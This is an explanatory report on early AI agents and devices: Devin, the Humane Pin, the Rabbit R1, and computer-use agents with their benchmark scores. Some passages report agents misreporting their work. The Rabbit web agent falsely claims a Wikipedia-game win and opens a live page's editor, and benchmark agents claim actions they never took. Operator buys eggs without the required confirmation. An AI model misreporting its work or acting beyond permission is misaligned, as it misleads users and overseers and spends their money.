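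The testers marked this task as inconclusive because the request was at fault. That is generous to Devin, since customers often ask for impossible things and part of an engineer's job is to tell them so. Each failed attempt was some evidence that the plan was wrong, but Devin responded each time by trying another way to carry it out.

#### A feature that took 90 minutes by hand

Another task was to add a feature to an existing application that stored values from earlier runs in a database. The feature had to compare those values with what a user typed in and show a message if they didn't match. The tester spent several hours trying to get Devin's version to work, then gave up and wrote the feature himself in about 90 minutes.

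Simple arithmetic shows why the loss was larger than the failure alone would suggest. Suppose a task takes *H* minutes by hand, instructing the agent and checking its work takes *s* minutes, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If the person does the job by hand whenever the agent fails, the average time is *s* + (1 − *p*)*H*, so the agent saves time only if *s* is less than *pH*.

At the 15% success rate Answer.AI found, giving Devin a 90-minute task is worthwhile only if the user spends less than 13.5 minutes working with Devin on it. If users could pick out tasks with a 90% chance of success, the limit would be 81 minutes. Devin could therefore have been valuable even with a low average success rate, as long as users could tell which tasks it was likely to complete.

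#### Nobody could tell which tasks would work

After a month, the testers could find no pattern that predicted which tasks Devin would complete, and they considered this a more serious problem than the low success rate. For example, Devin had connected Notion to Google Sheets without trouble, but when they asked it to connect a note-taking service to a writing tool and pointed it to the documentation for both, it produced code too tangled to use.

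Whitaker concluded that the tasks Devin could do were so small that he might as well do them himself, and he expected it to fail at the larger ones that might have saved him time. Isaac Flath complained instead that Devin's work often looked close to finished, so he kept correcting it until he had spent more time than he would have by starting again.

Twenty tasks are too few to give a precise success rate. Even if they were a random sample of programming work, three successes would be consistent with a true rate between about 5% and 36%. Twenty tasks are also too few to show whether Devin was weaker with existing code. It had no successes in nine tasks on existing code and three in the other 11, but there is about a one in seven chance of seeing no successes in those nine if the three had fallen on tasks at random.

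The sample was also not random, because the testers chose the tasks themselves. They also gave the instructions and judged the results. At least seven of the 14 failures involved nbdev or FastHTML, two programming tools that people at Answer.AI had helped to create. Models had probably been trained on less code written with these than with more common tools, so another company might have had better results.

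That excuse is only partly convincing, because Wu had specifically promised that Devin could learn unfamiliar technologies. Hamel Husain wrote that the team had given Devin plenty of documentation and examples. Most companies also have their own code that no model has seen. The testers mentioned neither tool in describing the other seven failures. Counting all three inconclusive results as successes would raise the success rate to only 30%.

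### Prices and customers since 2025

In April 2025, Cognition lowered the cost of trying Devin with a pay-as-you-go plan starting at $20. The news site TechCrunch estimated that $20 initially bought only about two hours of active work, according to Turing Post. A year later, Cognition offered a free plan, individual plans at $20 and $200 a month, and team plans from $80 a month.

Cognition also concentrated on jobs that suited Devin. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer, Wu gave a 2025 talk that discussed repetitive migrations, where the same kind of change has to be made in thousands of files. A customer can write out the steps for one file and check each result with software. Wu chose these migrations because occasional success at harder work would not be enough for a procedure that had to work ten thousand times.

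Migrating code was a much narrower job than the one Cognition had announced. A migration also consists of many short tasks rather than one long task, since each file can be changed separately. The work is still valuable because engineers find it tedious. The Brazilian bank Nubank reported that Devin made its engineers 8 to 12 times as efficient at reorganising a large codebase.

Most of the figures on how often people accept Devin's work come from companies with something to sell. Developers usually submit code as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews and then merges into the project or rejects. Anthropic advertises that Cognition's weekly merged pull requests rose 3.5 times after Cognition adopted Claude Sonnet 3.6. More customers or more attempts could also have raised that number. gentic.news' *Devin* lists a merge rate of 67% on defined tasks, a figure that probably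 also came from Cognition.

*The Age of Async Agents*, Latent Space's 2026 interview with Yan, reports Cognition's figure that Devin makes 80% of the company's commits, or saved changes to its code. The share rose from 16% in January 2026 to 80% in March, according to a summary of the interview. Merged pull requests rose sevenfold while the number of engineers grew by only about 10%. The interview links the change to stronger models from Anthropic and OpenAI that were available by December 2025.

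The interviewer was Wang, who by then worked for Cognition. Commits can also be tiny, so 80% of commits may not be 80% of the work. Cognition's engineers also know better than anyone which tasks to give Devin and how to describe them. Even so, a fivefold rise in two months at one company is hard to explain without a real improvement in Devin, because the staff are unlikely to have become five times better at writing instructions in that time.

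Customers are paying for Cognition's products. The company's *More Devins in More Places* (2026) reports annualised revenue of $492 million in May and says use by large companies had grown more than tenfold since January. By 25 September the company had passed $1 billion, according to AI Engineer. Some of that revenue comes from Windsurf, a code editor that Cognition bought in July 2025, and Cognition does not publish how much comes from each product. Revenue also doesn't measure how much of Devin's work customers had to correct.

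Turing Post reports that Devin is now most useful for well-defined jobs whose results are easy to check, such as software upgrades, and that people still need to prepare open-ended work carefully. It cites a January 2025 review in The Register for a 15% success rate on "unscoped" tasks. This appears to be Answer.AI's result, which The Register had covered. If so, "unscoped" is misleading, because several of the failed tasks were quite specific. One of them, a request for an author's 25 latest papers, included instructions for handling paywalls.

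The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists Devin's benchmark result as 13.86%, the score announced at launch. Neither that score nor Answer.AI's trial shows how well Devin works in late 2026. Testers from outside Cognition could measure the change with little effort by rerunning Answer.AI's 20 tasks.

### Factoring a record number

On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, announced that he had factored RSA-260, a 260-digit (862-bit) number made by multiplying two secret prime numbers. RSA encryption protects messages with numbers of this kind and is secure only as long as nobody can recover the primes. The security company RSA published a list of such numbers in 1991 as a challenge, and Cook confirms in *New RSA number factored* (2026) that RSA-260 was the largest of them factored up to that point.

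Lu first joked that he had used pencil and paper, so Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* (2026) reported that he had apparently not used AI. He later explained that he had used Devin to develop and run the software. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Devin had adapted existing open-source factoring programs to graphics processors, and the programs ran on otherwise idle machines.

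The previous record was RSA-250, from 2020. Emmanuel Thomé, one of the researchers who set it, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation. He called the result "certainly feasible", but not easy. The result doesn't directly threaten current encryption, since RSA keys in practical use have about 2,000 bits or more.

This was much harder than anything Answer.AI had asked of Devin, but it was also a favourable case. Anyone can check the answer with one division, so there was no danger of accepting a wrong result that looked right. Lu had also found a factor of another enormous number in 2019, and he could recognise when the work was going wrong. One success by an employee of the maker is weak evidence of how often Devin would succeed for an ordinary customer.

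Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude's help. Devin was therefore not the only agent that could help an expert with such work, which suggests that better models mattered more than anything specific to Cognition's scaffold.

### Which causes explain the shortfall?

Cognition made a false claim with its Upwork video. It announced that Devin had completed real jobs and made money, but the video showed neither. The company published the method, failures and code behind its SWE-bench result, so that claim was not false. The title "AI software engineer" is harder to judge because it has no exact meaning.

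Some of the problems Answer.AI found were with Devin as a product. At $500 a month, it was a poor purchase for anyone who had to redo most of its work. Its design also encouraged people to leave it alone for hours, when an early correction might have prevented a task from failing. The testers abandoned one of Devin's attempts and finished the task step by step in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. This suggests the AI models of the time could do more with a person guiding them, although Cursor may have used a different model.

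Most of the shortfall was probably model failure. The best evidence is Cognition's own experiment with the hidden tests, in which Devin had a working environment, a precise target and the chance to retry, but still failed 77% of the time. The later rise in accepted work after changes of model also suggests this, even allowing for the interests of the companies that reported it.

The Railway case could belong to either category. A scaffold could have stopped Devin after a few hours and made it ask for help, but deciding that a request is impossible takes judgement, which has to come from the model. Cognition has since changed Devin so that a person can approve its plan before it starts work, but this would help only if the person or Devin noticed that the plan could not work.

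## Why did the Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit R1 fail?

Cognition sold Devin to engineers, who could read and test the code it wrote. Humane and Rabbit sold their devices to the general public for much smaller jobs, such as ordering a taxi or playing an album, which most people can do on a phone in a minute or two. Because these jobs are so short, the devices' failures aren't evidence that agents drift off task over hours of work.

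### The Ai Pin

Former Apple employees Imran Chaudhri and Bethany Bongiorno ran Humane. Their Pin was a small aluminium computer that attached to clothing with a magnet. It had a camera, microphones and a speaker but no screen. The wearer tapped it and spoke, and it replied aloud or projected green text onto the wearer's palm.

Wong writes in *Humane's Ai Pin Isn't Ready to Replace Your Phone* that by the time reviewers got the Pin, Humane had backed away from the idea that it could replace a phone. The Pin cost $699 plus a compulsory $24 a month for a phone number, mobile data, AI models and storage, or $987 for the first year.

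Wong wore the Pin for more than a week. Phone calls and dictated messages worked well, and he liked asking it for places to eat, although it couldn't give directions to them. The Pin could take six seconds to answer a question about the weather, while Alexa and Siri answered almost immediately. One explanation, from David Pierce, who reviewed the Pin for The Verge, is that it had to send almost every request through Humane's servers, which was "at best quite slow and at worst a total failure" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2024).

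The answers were also often wrong. When the YouTube gadget reviewer Marques Brownlee asked about the Nets basketball team's next game, the Pin replied that it had no information about the opponent, which he quickly found on Google, according to Gizmodo. Wong told the Pin to remember that he didn't like shopping at Walmart, and it stored the note. When he later asked where he didn't like to shop, it replied that it had no specific information.

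Late one night, Wong asked the Pin to describe his living room through its camera. It correctly identified the cat and the computer but also described trees outside a window whose blinds were down. When he asked how it knew about the trees, it added several buildings and a blue sky.

Wong's Pin overheated at least a dozen times, and each time he had to wait for it to cool down. The problem wasn't limited to his unit. WIRED's reviewer got a heat warning after three questions, according to Tom's Guide's *Humane AI Pin review roundup*, and a New York Times reviewer's Pin shut down during a photo shoot, according to GZERO.

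Humane sold about 10,000 Pins, against a target of 100,000. *The downfall of AI startup Humane* (Lazzaro, 2025) cites a report by The Verge that customers returned more Pins each day than the company sold in the months after the launch. In October 2024, Humane cut the price to $499 for a version with fewer accessories. It also warned owners not to use the charging case, which could catch fire.

HP bought Humane's software and intellectual property and hired most of its staff in February 2025, according to Nolan (2025) in *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million*. HP paid $116 million, about half of the $230 million investors had put into Humane, and did not take over the Pin business. Humane switched off the servers on 28 February, so every Pin lost its assistant. Only customers still within the 90-day return period could get a refund.

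### The R1 and its "large action model"

The R1 was a bright orange, pocket-sized device that cost $199. Jesse Lyu, Rabbit's chief executive, presented it in January 2024 as an addition to the phone rather than a replacement, according to Gizmodo's *Rabbit R1 Review*. The first 10,000 sold out in 24 hours, according to the company's release timeline, *building in public*. Preorders eventually passed 100,000.

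Rabbit attributed the R1's abilities to a "large action model" (LAM), which turns a spoken request into actions in other companies' services (Lazzaro, 2024, *You'll probably need to learn a new acronym*). Rabbit promised that its LAM would learn to operate any app. That would have been an advance, because voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri generally needed a special connection to each service. *rabbit's r1 Personal AI Device (PAD)*, by the market research company Forrester, reported the claim that the R1's software would work with any device, platform or app, but said its analysts weren't sure what the LAM was.

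When the first R1s reached customers, Rabbit's large action model supported four services: Uber for taxis, DoorDash for meals, Spotify for music and Midjourney for generating images. Gizmodo's reviewer had trouble with three of them. The first Uber request had the wrong pick-up point and destination, but the second worked. On Spotify, the R1 got song and artist names wrong and couldn't find the reviewer's own playlists. Midjourney worked only after a day of troubleshooting with Rabbit's staff.

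DoorDash ordering worked on the R1, but the reviewer still preferred a phone because choosing a meal means looking through many options on a large screen. The R1's battery lasted five to six hours, although Rabbit sold the device as an all-day companion.

Other reviewers had similar problems. Pierce asked for Beyoncé's new album and got a lullaby version of "Crazy in Love" by another artist. Digital Trends found that the R1's camera feature described some scenes accurately but identified a phone as a camera. It also identified the reviewer's dog, a pit bull and boxer mix, once as a golden retriever and once as a rottweiler.

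### How a script operates a website

Rabbit's software controlled these services through Playwright, a free tool that lets a program operate a web browser. Developers mostly use it to test their own websites.

A customer first logged in to a service, such as Uber, through a browser running on Rabbit's servers. Rabbit saved the session cookie, a piece of data that keeps a user logged in. When the customer later asked for a taxi, a browser on the server used the cookie to open the account, and commands sent through Playwright filled in the booking. A simple script for this might have five steps:

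1. Open the booking page.
2. Find the box labelled "Pick-up" and type the first address.
3. Find the box labelled "Destination" and type the second address.
4. Choose the cheapest car.
5. Click the button labelled "Request".

Such a script is fast, cheap, and does the same thing every time. But it works only while the page matches what the programmer saw when writing the script. If Uber renames the "Request" button "Confirm", the script searches for "Request" until it times out with an error.

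Some changes do more damage because the script doesn't report an error. For example, the programmer might have identified the boxes by their order on the page instead of by their labels. If Uber then moves the destination box to the top, the script puts each address in the wrong box and orders a taxi for the reverse journey. A person would adapt to either change almost without noticing.

The work of repairing scripts also limits how many services a company can support this way. Suppose a script has 12 steps, and each has a one in a thousand chance of breaking in any given week. The script then has about a 54% chance (0.999^624) of lasting a year without repair. Four such scripts would need two or three repairs a year, which a small company could easily manage. A thousand would need more than 600, and somebody would have to write all the scripts first. A company could therefore sensibly use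 fixed scripts to support four services, but never to support every app.

### Did the large action model exist?

Critics who examined some of Rabbit's code in 2024 alleged that the R1 had no large action model of the kind Rabbit had described and instead ran handwritten Playwright scripts for each service. If they were right, Rabbit's description was false, because a handwritten script for Uber involves no learning and can't operate another app.

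Rabbit replied that Playwright was only the tool the LAM used to issue commands. It said each customer's browser ran in a container, a sealed-off part of the server. Rabbit said it expected customers to be able to take full control of their containers, so it kept the LAM elsewhere and put very little code in them. This is a reasonable precaution, and it means that finding only simple Playwright code in a container would not prove that the LAM didn't exist.

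But Rabbit's statement also partly supports the critics. Rabbit described neural systems, which learn from data, as capable but slow and unstable, and symbolic systems, which follow written rules, as rigid but stable and efficient. It wrote that most consumer apps were structured enough for a "state machine" to help drive most of their functions. A state machine is a program with a fixed list of situations and a fixed response to each, which is close to what the critics had alleged. Rabbit did not explain how much of an Uber booking depended on fixed rules and how much on a trained model.

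The reviewers' results can't settle whether the R1 used a model or a script, since either could have entered the wrong pick-up point. The short list of services is better evidence, because a model that had learned to use apps in general should have been able to attempt a fifth one, even if badly, and R1 customers could not try this at launch. Whatever was running on its servers, Rabbit did not deliver the LAM it had described, so this part of the failure was a false claim.

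Customers also rarely used these features. Rabbit reported that the LAM served over 40,000 requests for "tens of thousands of customers". If that means at least 20,000 people, they made at most about two requests each on average.

### The later web agent and teach mode

Later in 2024, Rabbit released the LAM playground, an agent meant to work on any website. It chose each action based on what was on the page, much like the computer-use agents that Anthropic and OpenAI released around the same time.

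In Android Authority's *I tried Rabbit's LAM Playground, and I'm still disappointed*, the tester first asked the agent to find the best clear iPhone case and add it to his Amazon cart. The agent found one, but Amazon responded with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, and blocked the agent even after the tester solved it. The same thing happened on Tripadvisor when he asked about taco restaurants.

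He then asked for a blue case for a different phone. No CAPTCHA appeared this time, but the agent picked the first case on Amazon's list, which wasn't available in blue. It switched between the same five colours for about 20 minutes until the request timed out. A fixed script would have stopped with an error much sooner. The agent was flexible enough to keep trying, but it never tried a different case, just as Devin kept looking for a way to do something that Railway didn't support.

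The tester also had the agent play the Wikipedia game, in which players get from one article to another using only links. The agent got stuck, typed the target article's name into the search bar and said it had won. When the tester objected, the agent opened the editor for a live Wikipedia page, as if to add the missing term.

In November 2024, Rabbit added teach mode, which let customers create new skills for their R1 by describing each step in ordinary language. In *The Rabbit R1 is an example*, Lazzaro (2024) describes an early tester teaching it to draft a Twitter post with instructions such as clicking the icon that opens a new post, clicking inside the text box, and typing the text. Lazzaro thought this might look like the most tedious way possible to do something.

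Twenty early testers of teach mode created more than 400 lessons, and Rabbit planned a store where customers could buy lessons from one another. The company warned that teach mode was experimental and its output unpredictable. A lesson in ordinary language might handle a renamed button better than a script would, because a model interprets it. But Rabbit had promised a model that would learn to use apps by itself, and teach mode left much of that work to customers.

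### Which faults would a stronger model have cured?

The table sorts the main faults by cause, using the definitions from the first section.

| Device | Fault | Cause | Would a stronger model have cured it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin | Six seconds for a simple answer | Product failure | No |
| Pin | Overheating and a charging case that could catch fire | Product failure | No |
| Pin | No directions, calendar or timers | Product failure | No |
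| Pin | Features shown in demonstrations but missing at launch | False claim | No |
| Pin | Stored note about Walmart not found | Probably product failure | Perhaps |
| Pin | Invented view through closed blinds | Model failure | Mostly |
| R1 | Five to six hours of battery life | Product failure | No |
| R1 | Wrong addresses for a taxi | Model or product failure | Perhaps |
| R1 | Wrong music, phone and dog breed | Probably model failure | Mostly |
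| R1 | Four services instead of any app | False claim | Yes, if it could use unfamiliar apps |
| R1 web agent | Stuck on one phone case; cheated at the Wikipedia game | Model failure | Yes |
| R1 web agent | Blocked by Amazon and Tripadvisor | Product failure | No |

Some of these verdicts are uncertain. The Pin had stored Wong's note about Walmart, so either the scaffold failed to add it to the prompt or the model failed to use it. Bongiorno told Wong that server faults at Humane, faults at the music service Tidal or a weak wireless signal could also cause bad answers. Someone wearing the Pin could not tell which of these had caused a bad answer.

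Chaudhri had demonstrated features that the Pin lacked when it went on sale, such as email, visual shopping and nutritional advice. This meets the definition of a false claim, but Humane published a schedule for adding some of the missing features, so a careful buyer would have known that the Pin was incomplete. Rabbit's claim was more misleading, because the LAM was the main reason to buy an R1.

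The Pin would probably have failed even with a perfect model, since it would still have overheated, responded slowly and been unable to give directions. A better model would have helped the R1 more, because the device needed a capable one to operate every app. But it would not have fixed the R1's battery or its touchscreen, which worked only for typing, according to Tom's Guide's *Rabbit R1 review*. Rabbit could fix those problems with ordinary software. The company's timeline lists an update, released one week after the first deliveries, that improved battery performance by up to five times.

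### AI devices since 2025

In 2025, Rabbit released new software for the R1 that made its touchscreen work properly. Engadget's *Rabbit plots its redemption arc* described the update as a significant improvement. Customers could now describe a small app aloud and have an agent write the code. With Lyu's help, Engadget's reviewer made a working guitar tuner this way in about five minutes. This was useful, but it wasn't what Rabbit had originally promised. Lyu told Engadget that the biggest barrier for the R1 was that "no one wants to carry around two devices".

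Rabbit got closer to its original promise in early 2026. Rabbit's *first major update of 2026* (2026) introduced DLAM, an agent that operates a computer when the customer plugs an R1 into it. In one of the company's examples, DLAM researches Tesla's share price, enters the data in Excel, writes a report in Word and emails it. Rabbit acknowledged that DLAM made mistakes and was too slow. Rabbit's own examples also don't show how often DLAM succeeds.

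By September, customers no longer needed an R1 to use such an agent. OS3, Rabbit's newest software, works on up to five of a customer's own computers and takes requests through a browser or a messaging app, according to TechSpot's *Rabbit launches OS3, an agentic AI platform for desktop, Telegram, and iMessage* (2026). Customers choose the model and pay its provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to use it. Rabbit has stopped making the R1 and plans no successor, though it is working on a portable computer for programmers.

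This suggests that stronger models helped with the promise to operate any app but did not give people enough reason to carry an R1. OS3 still shares a weakness with the Pin. Task data passes through Rabbit's servers, according to *Rabbit's new OS lives in the cloud and borrows your laptop* (Pogorelec, 2026), so customers depend on a small company staying in business.

Lyu insists that the R1 was a commercial success, saying that Rabbit shipped more than 100,000 devices with a return rate below 5% and a gross margin of 45% to 50%. Selling 100,000 devices at the full price of $199 would have brought in about $20 million, leaving $9 million to $10 million after manufacturing costs. That compares well with the Pin, but Rabbit has raised about $60 million, and some employees went on strike because they had not been paid for months. Advance orders had passed 100,000, so most sales probably came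 before the reviews.

#### Permission to use other companies' websites

Even the largest companies have trouble getting their agents onto some websites. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI agent, from shopping on its site in September 2026. Amazon cited concerns about security, privacy and transparency. It also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

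Ifeng's Chinese-language article *Can OS3 do what Muse and Instinct can't?* (2026) argues that getting an agent to place an order is a separate problem from getting shops to allow it. Shops earn money from advertisements and product recommendations, and they could lose that income if customers send agents to shop for them. Lyu responded to Muse's troubles by saying that Rabbit had been through the same troubles a year and a half earlier.

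Meta has responded by making agreements with other companies. The grocery service Instacart announced a partnership, and the travel technology company Duffel now gives Muse users in the United States live flight prices. A small company like Rabbit would find such deals harder to get. Relying on them also brings back the limit that the LAM was meant to remove, since the agent can use only the services that have agreed.

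#### Whether anyone needs a separate device

Tony Fadell, who led the creation of Apple's iPod, argued in a talk that the R1, the Pin and a third device, the Limitless Pendant, didn't meet a real need (Sina, *"Father of the iPod" Fadell on why the Rabbit R1 and other first AI devices failed*, 2026). He doesn't think the first AI devices failed mainly because of their models. The reviews from 2024 support him to some extent. For example, Gizmodo's reviewer preferred a phone for ordering food even when the R1 got the order right.

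Large companies are nevertheless making similar devices. Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket device with a screen of about two inches and its own 5G connection, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget* (2026). Meta advertises it for notes, reminders and tasks. It will have a much stronger model than the R1 had in 2024, but people will still have to carry it alongside a phone, and some shops will still refuse orders it places.

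OpenAI's first device may avoid part of this problem. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) reports plans to release a speaker in early 2027. A speaker normally stays at home and plugs into the wall, so its owner would not have to carry a second device or worry about the battery.

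## What could the first computer-use agents do, and what can their successors do?

Rabbit had promised an AI that could operate ordinary apps and websites. Anthropic and OpenAI attempted much the same thing without selling a device. Their agents are a better test of the underlying models because they ran on normal computers, so weak batteries and overheating can't explain their failures.

### From screenshot to click

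A computer-use agent runs the usual agent loop, but its model receives screenshots. On an airline's website, for example, the model might reason that the date box is still empty and then specify a click 640 pixels from the left of the screen and 410 from the top. The scaffold makes that click with a virtual mouse and sends back a new screenshot.

Finding the right point to click is a large part of the work. A fixed script can look up a button by its label, but the model has only a picture of the screen, and a click 30 pixels too low might select the wrong date. Because it works from the picture, the agent can try any program with a visual interface, including one that nobody prepared it for.

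The agents were also slow. *OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of their speed, reports that they took tens of minutes to do tasks that people finish in a few minutes. They spent most of that time on model calls for planning and reviewing progress. Steps late in a task could take three times as long as early ones, probably because the model had a longer history to process.

### Claims and warnings at launch

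Anthropic released computer use to developers in October 2024. Developers had to supply their own computer and send Claude screenshots, as Willison explained in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (2024).

Anthropic named six companies, including Cognition and DoorDash, that had begun exploring tasks with dozens or even hundreds of steps, but it did not claim that Claude completed those tasks reliably. In the same announcement, it warned that Claude still had difficulty scrolling, dragging and zooming, and advised developers to start with low-risk tasks. An agent that has trouble scrolling can't use most websites the way people do, so Claude was much less ready for long tasks than the examples implied.

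OpenAI made bolder claims for Operator in January 2025, writing that the model behind it could break a task into steps, correct itself and adapt to unexpected changes. But OpenAI did not expect the model to be reliable in every situation, and it limited what Operator would do. Operator declined banking transactions, and users had to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email. OpenAI had trained the model to ask for confirmation before placing an order or sending a message.

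OpenAI published the results of a few requests that it had tried ten times each. They include these six:

| Request | Successes in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Make a playlist of popular songs from the 1990s | 10 |
| Enter a shopping list in a to-do app | 10 |
| Find a London concert hall, with hints about using the website | 8 |
| Find the same concert hall, without the hints | 3 |
| Find a Seattle townhouse that meets several conditions | 3 |
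| Format a short text in an unfamiliar editor | 4 |

The hints for the concert hall were only the exact hours of the booking and an instruction for Operator to check the website's filters. With only ten attempts, a gap that large would appear about one time in 14 even if the hints made no difference. If they did help, a user had to know the website well enough to guide the agent, and could probably have done the search by hand with little extra effort.

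### The first scores on OSWorld

OSWorld, the best-known benchmark for these agents, has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, Windows and macOS, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). In one, the agent has to download the remaining lecture slides for a programming course into an open folder and leave the file names unchanged. Software checks the state of the computer afterwards. People completed 72.4% of the tasks.

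Claude scored 14.9% at launch, and 22.0% when Anthropic allowed it more steps. Three months later, the model behind Operator scored 38.1%. It still failed more than six in ten tasks, most of which take a person only a couple of minutes.

OpenAI also put the test computer's dock, a strip of icons for opening programs, on the right of the screen instead of the left. A person would hardly notice the difference, but OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) acknowledges that it improved the model's performance.

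### How much harder were live websites?

Operator's highest launch score was 87% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites such as Amazon and Google Maps. OpenAI noted that most of these tasks were relatively simple. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) showed how simple by building a crude agent that could only search Google, open one of the results and look for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

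WebVoyager covers only 15 websites. A language model usually grades each attempt, relying partly on the agent's own final message. Agents sometimes claimed in that message to have taken actions they had not taken, and the grader accepted the claims.

Xue and colleagues therefore assembled Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. They started each agent on the right website and told it not to use Google. At least two people checked every attempt, and a third settled any disagreements.

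| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% |
| Anthropic's computer use, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Anthropic's computer use, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

Browser Use, an open-source agent, had the largest drop. Its developers had reported a WebVoyager score close to 90%, about three times its score on Online-Mind2Web. Operator's score dropped by about 26 points. Online-Mind2Web's tasks were harder and the agents could not use Google, so the drops don't show how much of the WebVoyager scores came from lenient grading.

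Operator completed 83.1% of the easy tasks, which took a person up to five steps, but did much worse on longer ones. Nearly 58% of its errors involved filters and sorting, such as overlooking a price limit or date in the request or entering the wrong range. It was also thorough but slow, taking 2.6 times as many steps as a person even on tasks it completed. A hard task could last 44 minutes.

The paper's title is a little harsh on the newest agents, though progress had been slower than the WebVoyager scores implied. Most later agents had failed to improve on SeeAct, which dated from early 2024. But Anthropic's score nearly doubled between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, on tasks chosen to expose inflated results. Xue and colleagues also saw Operator recheck the user's request and add missing filters without being prompted, which the older agents seldom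 did.

### Two reporters try to buy groceries

OpenAI had demonstrated Operator ordering groceries, so reporters tried the same thing. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, asked it to help him buy groceries on the delivery service Instacart. He expected it to ask where he lived and what he wanted. Instead, it began looking for milk at shops in Des Moines, Iowa, although he lives in California.

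Instacart may have offered shops in the wrong state because Operator's browser ran on a remote server, which would be a product failure. But a capable assistant would have asked for an address before searching. Auto-GPT's testers had complained two years earlier that it also failed to ask necessary questions.

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. It bought a dozen without asking him first, at a total cost of about $31 with delivery and other charges. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguard had failed.

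This was a revealing model failure because OpenAI had presented confirmation before a purchase as a protection against the model's other mistakes. The model had been trained to ask for confirmation, but training only makes a behaviour likely. A scaffold that blocked every purchase until the user approved it would be more reliable, though it would have to recognise the order button on every shop's website.

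Neither trial shows how often Operator went wrong. OpenAI's own ten-attempt tests suggest that Operator completed many simple errands, but a mistake could cost a customer money before anyone had a chance to notice it.

### OSWorld scores since 2025

Agents have become much better at short tasks. Most of the recent results come from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* lists a score of 31.3% for a version of OpenAI's original computer-use model, with a limit of 50 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 75.0%, according to LLM Stats. By June, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 85.0%, according to R&D World (2026).

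Yutori lists Fable 5 as completing 86.0% of these tasks on 1 August, and the top entry on its full board is at 90.2%. OpenAI's original model completed less than a third. This improvement supports the view that the first computer-use agents came early in a period of rapid progress.

GPT-5.4 was already above the human score of 72.4% on OSWorld. That doesn't show it is better with a computer than a skilled office worker, because the human score comes from the original version of the tasks and the people tested failed more than a quarter of them. A more serious limitation is that the median task takes a person only about two minutes, so a high score shows that an agent can navigate ordinary programs but not that it could take over an afternoon's work.

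### OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder benchmark that June, with 108 connected tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as in the first version.

In one task, the agent has to submit an expenses claim. It must read the company's guide, collect receipts from an email account, match them to bank charges and find the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email may change the claim while the agent is working. Some of the evidence is also inconsistent, so the agent should ask the user about it before submitting the form.

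XLANG Lab publishes two scores. The full-completion score is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every check. The partial score gives credit for each check passed, even if the task fails. An average task has about 27 checks, so an agent that passed 26 out of 27 every time would have a partial score of about 96% and a full-completion score of zero.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best in XLANG Lab's first tests, fully completing 20.6% of the tasks (about 22) with a partial score of 54.8%. Steel.dev, which collects published results, had many newer entries by late November 2026. The first two rows of the table below are from XLANG Lab's own tests, and the others are from Steel.dev's list.

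| Agent | Fully completed | Partial score | Tested by | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | XLANG Lab | June version |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab | June version |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI | Limit of 500 steps |
| Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI | Limit of 500 steps |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta | August version |
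| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 72.6% | OpenAI | Subset of the August version |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic | Modified tasks and grading |

Sai, an agent from the company Simular, had a higher partial score than Opus 5 but completed fewer tasks, so the columns need to be kept separate. A customer who wants a claim submitted correctly would care more about full completion, while someone who plans to finish the job themselves might prefer the agent that gets further on average.

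Fable 5.1's 41.7% is the highest full-completion score, but it came from a different and possibly easier test. Tabbit's copy of Anthropic's comparison table appears to put Opus 5 at 39.6% under the same conditions, about eight points above Snorkel AI's result for that model. Most of Fable 5.1's lead over the other agents may therefore come from the changes to the tasks and grading. On the standard tests, the best agents complete just under a third of the tasks.

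That is still about 50% more than Opus 4.8 completed in June. XLANG Lab revised the benchmark in August, which could explain part of the rise. The revision probably doesn't explain most of it, because partial scores from Snorkel AI, which co-developed the benchmark, agree closely with those that Anthropic and OpenAI reported for the same models.

Steel.dev has no result for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. The model improved sharply on other tests of long tasks. Vonk (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* that it scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses the kind of jobs people give to freelancers, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1.

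#### Speed and cost

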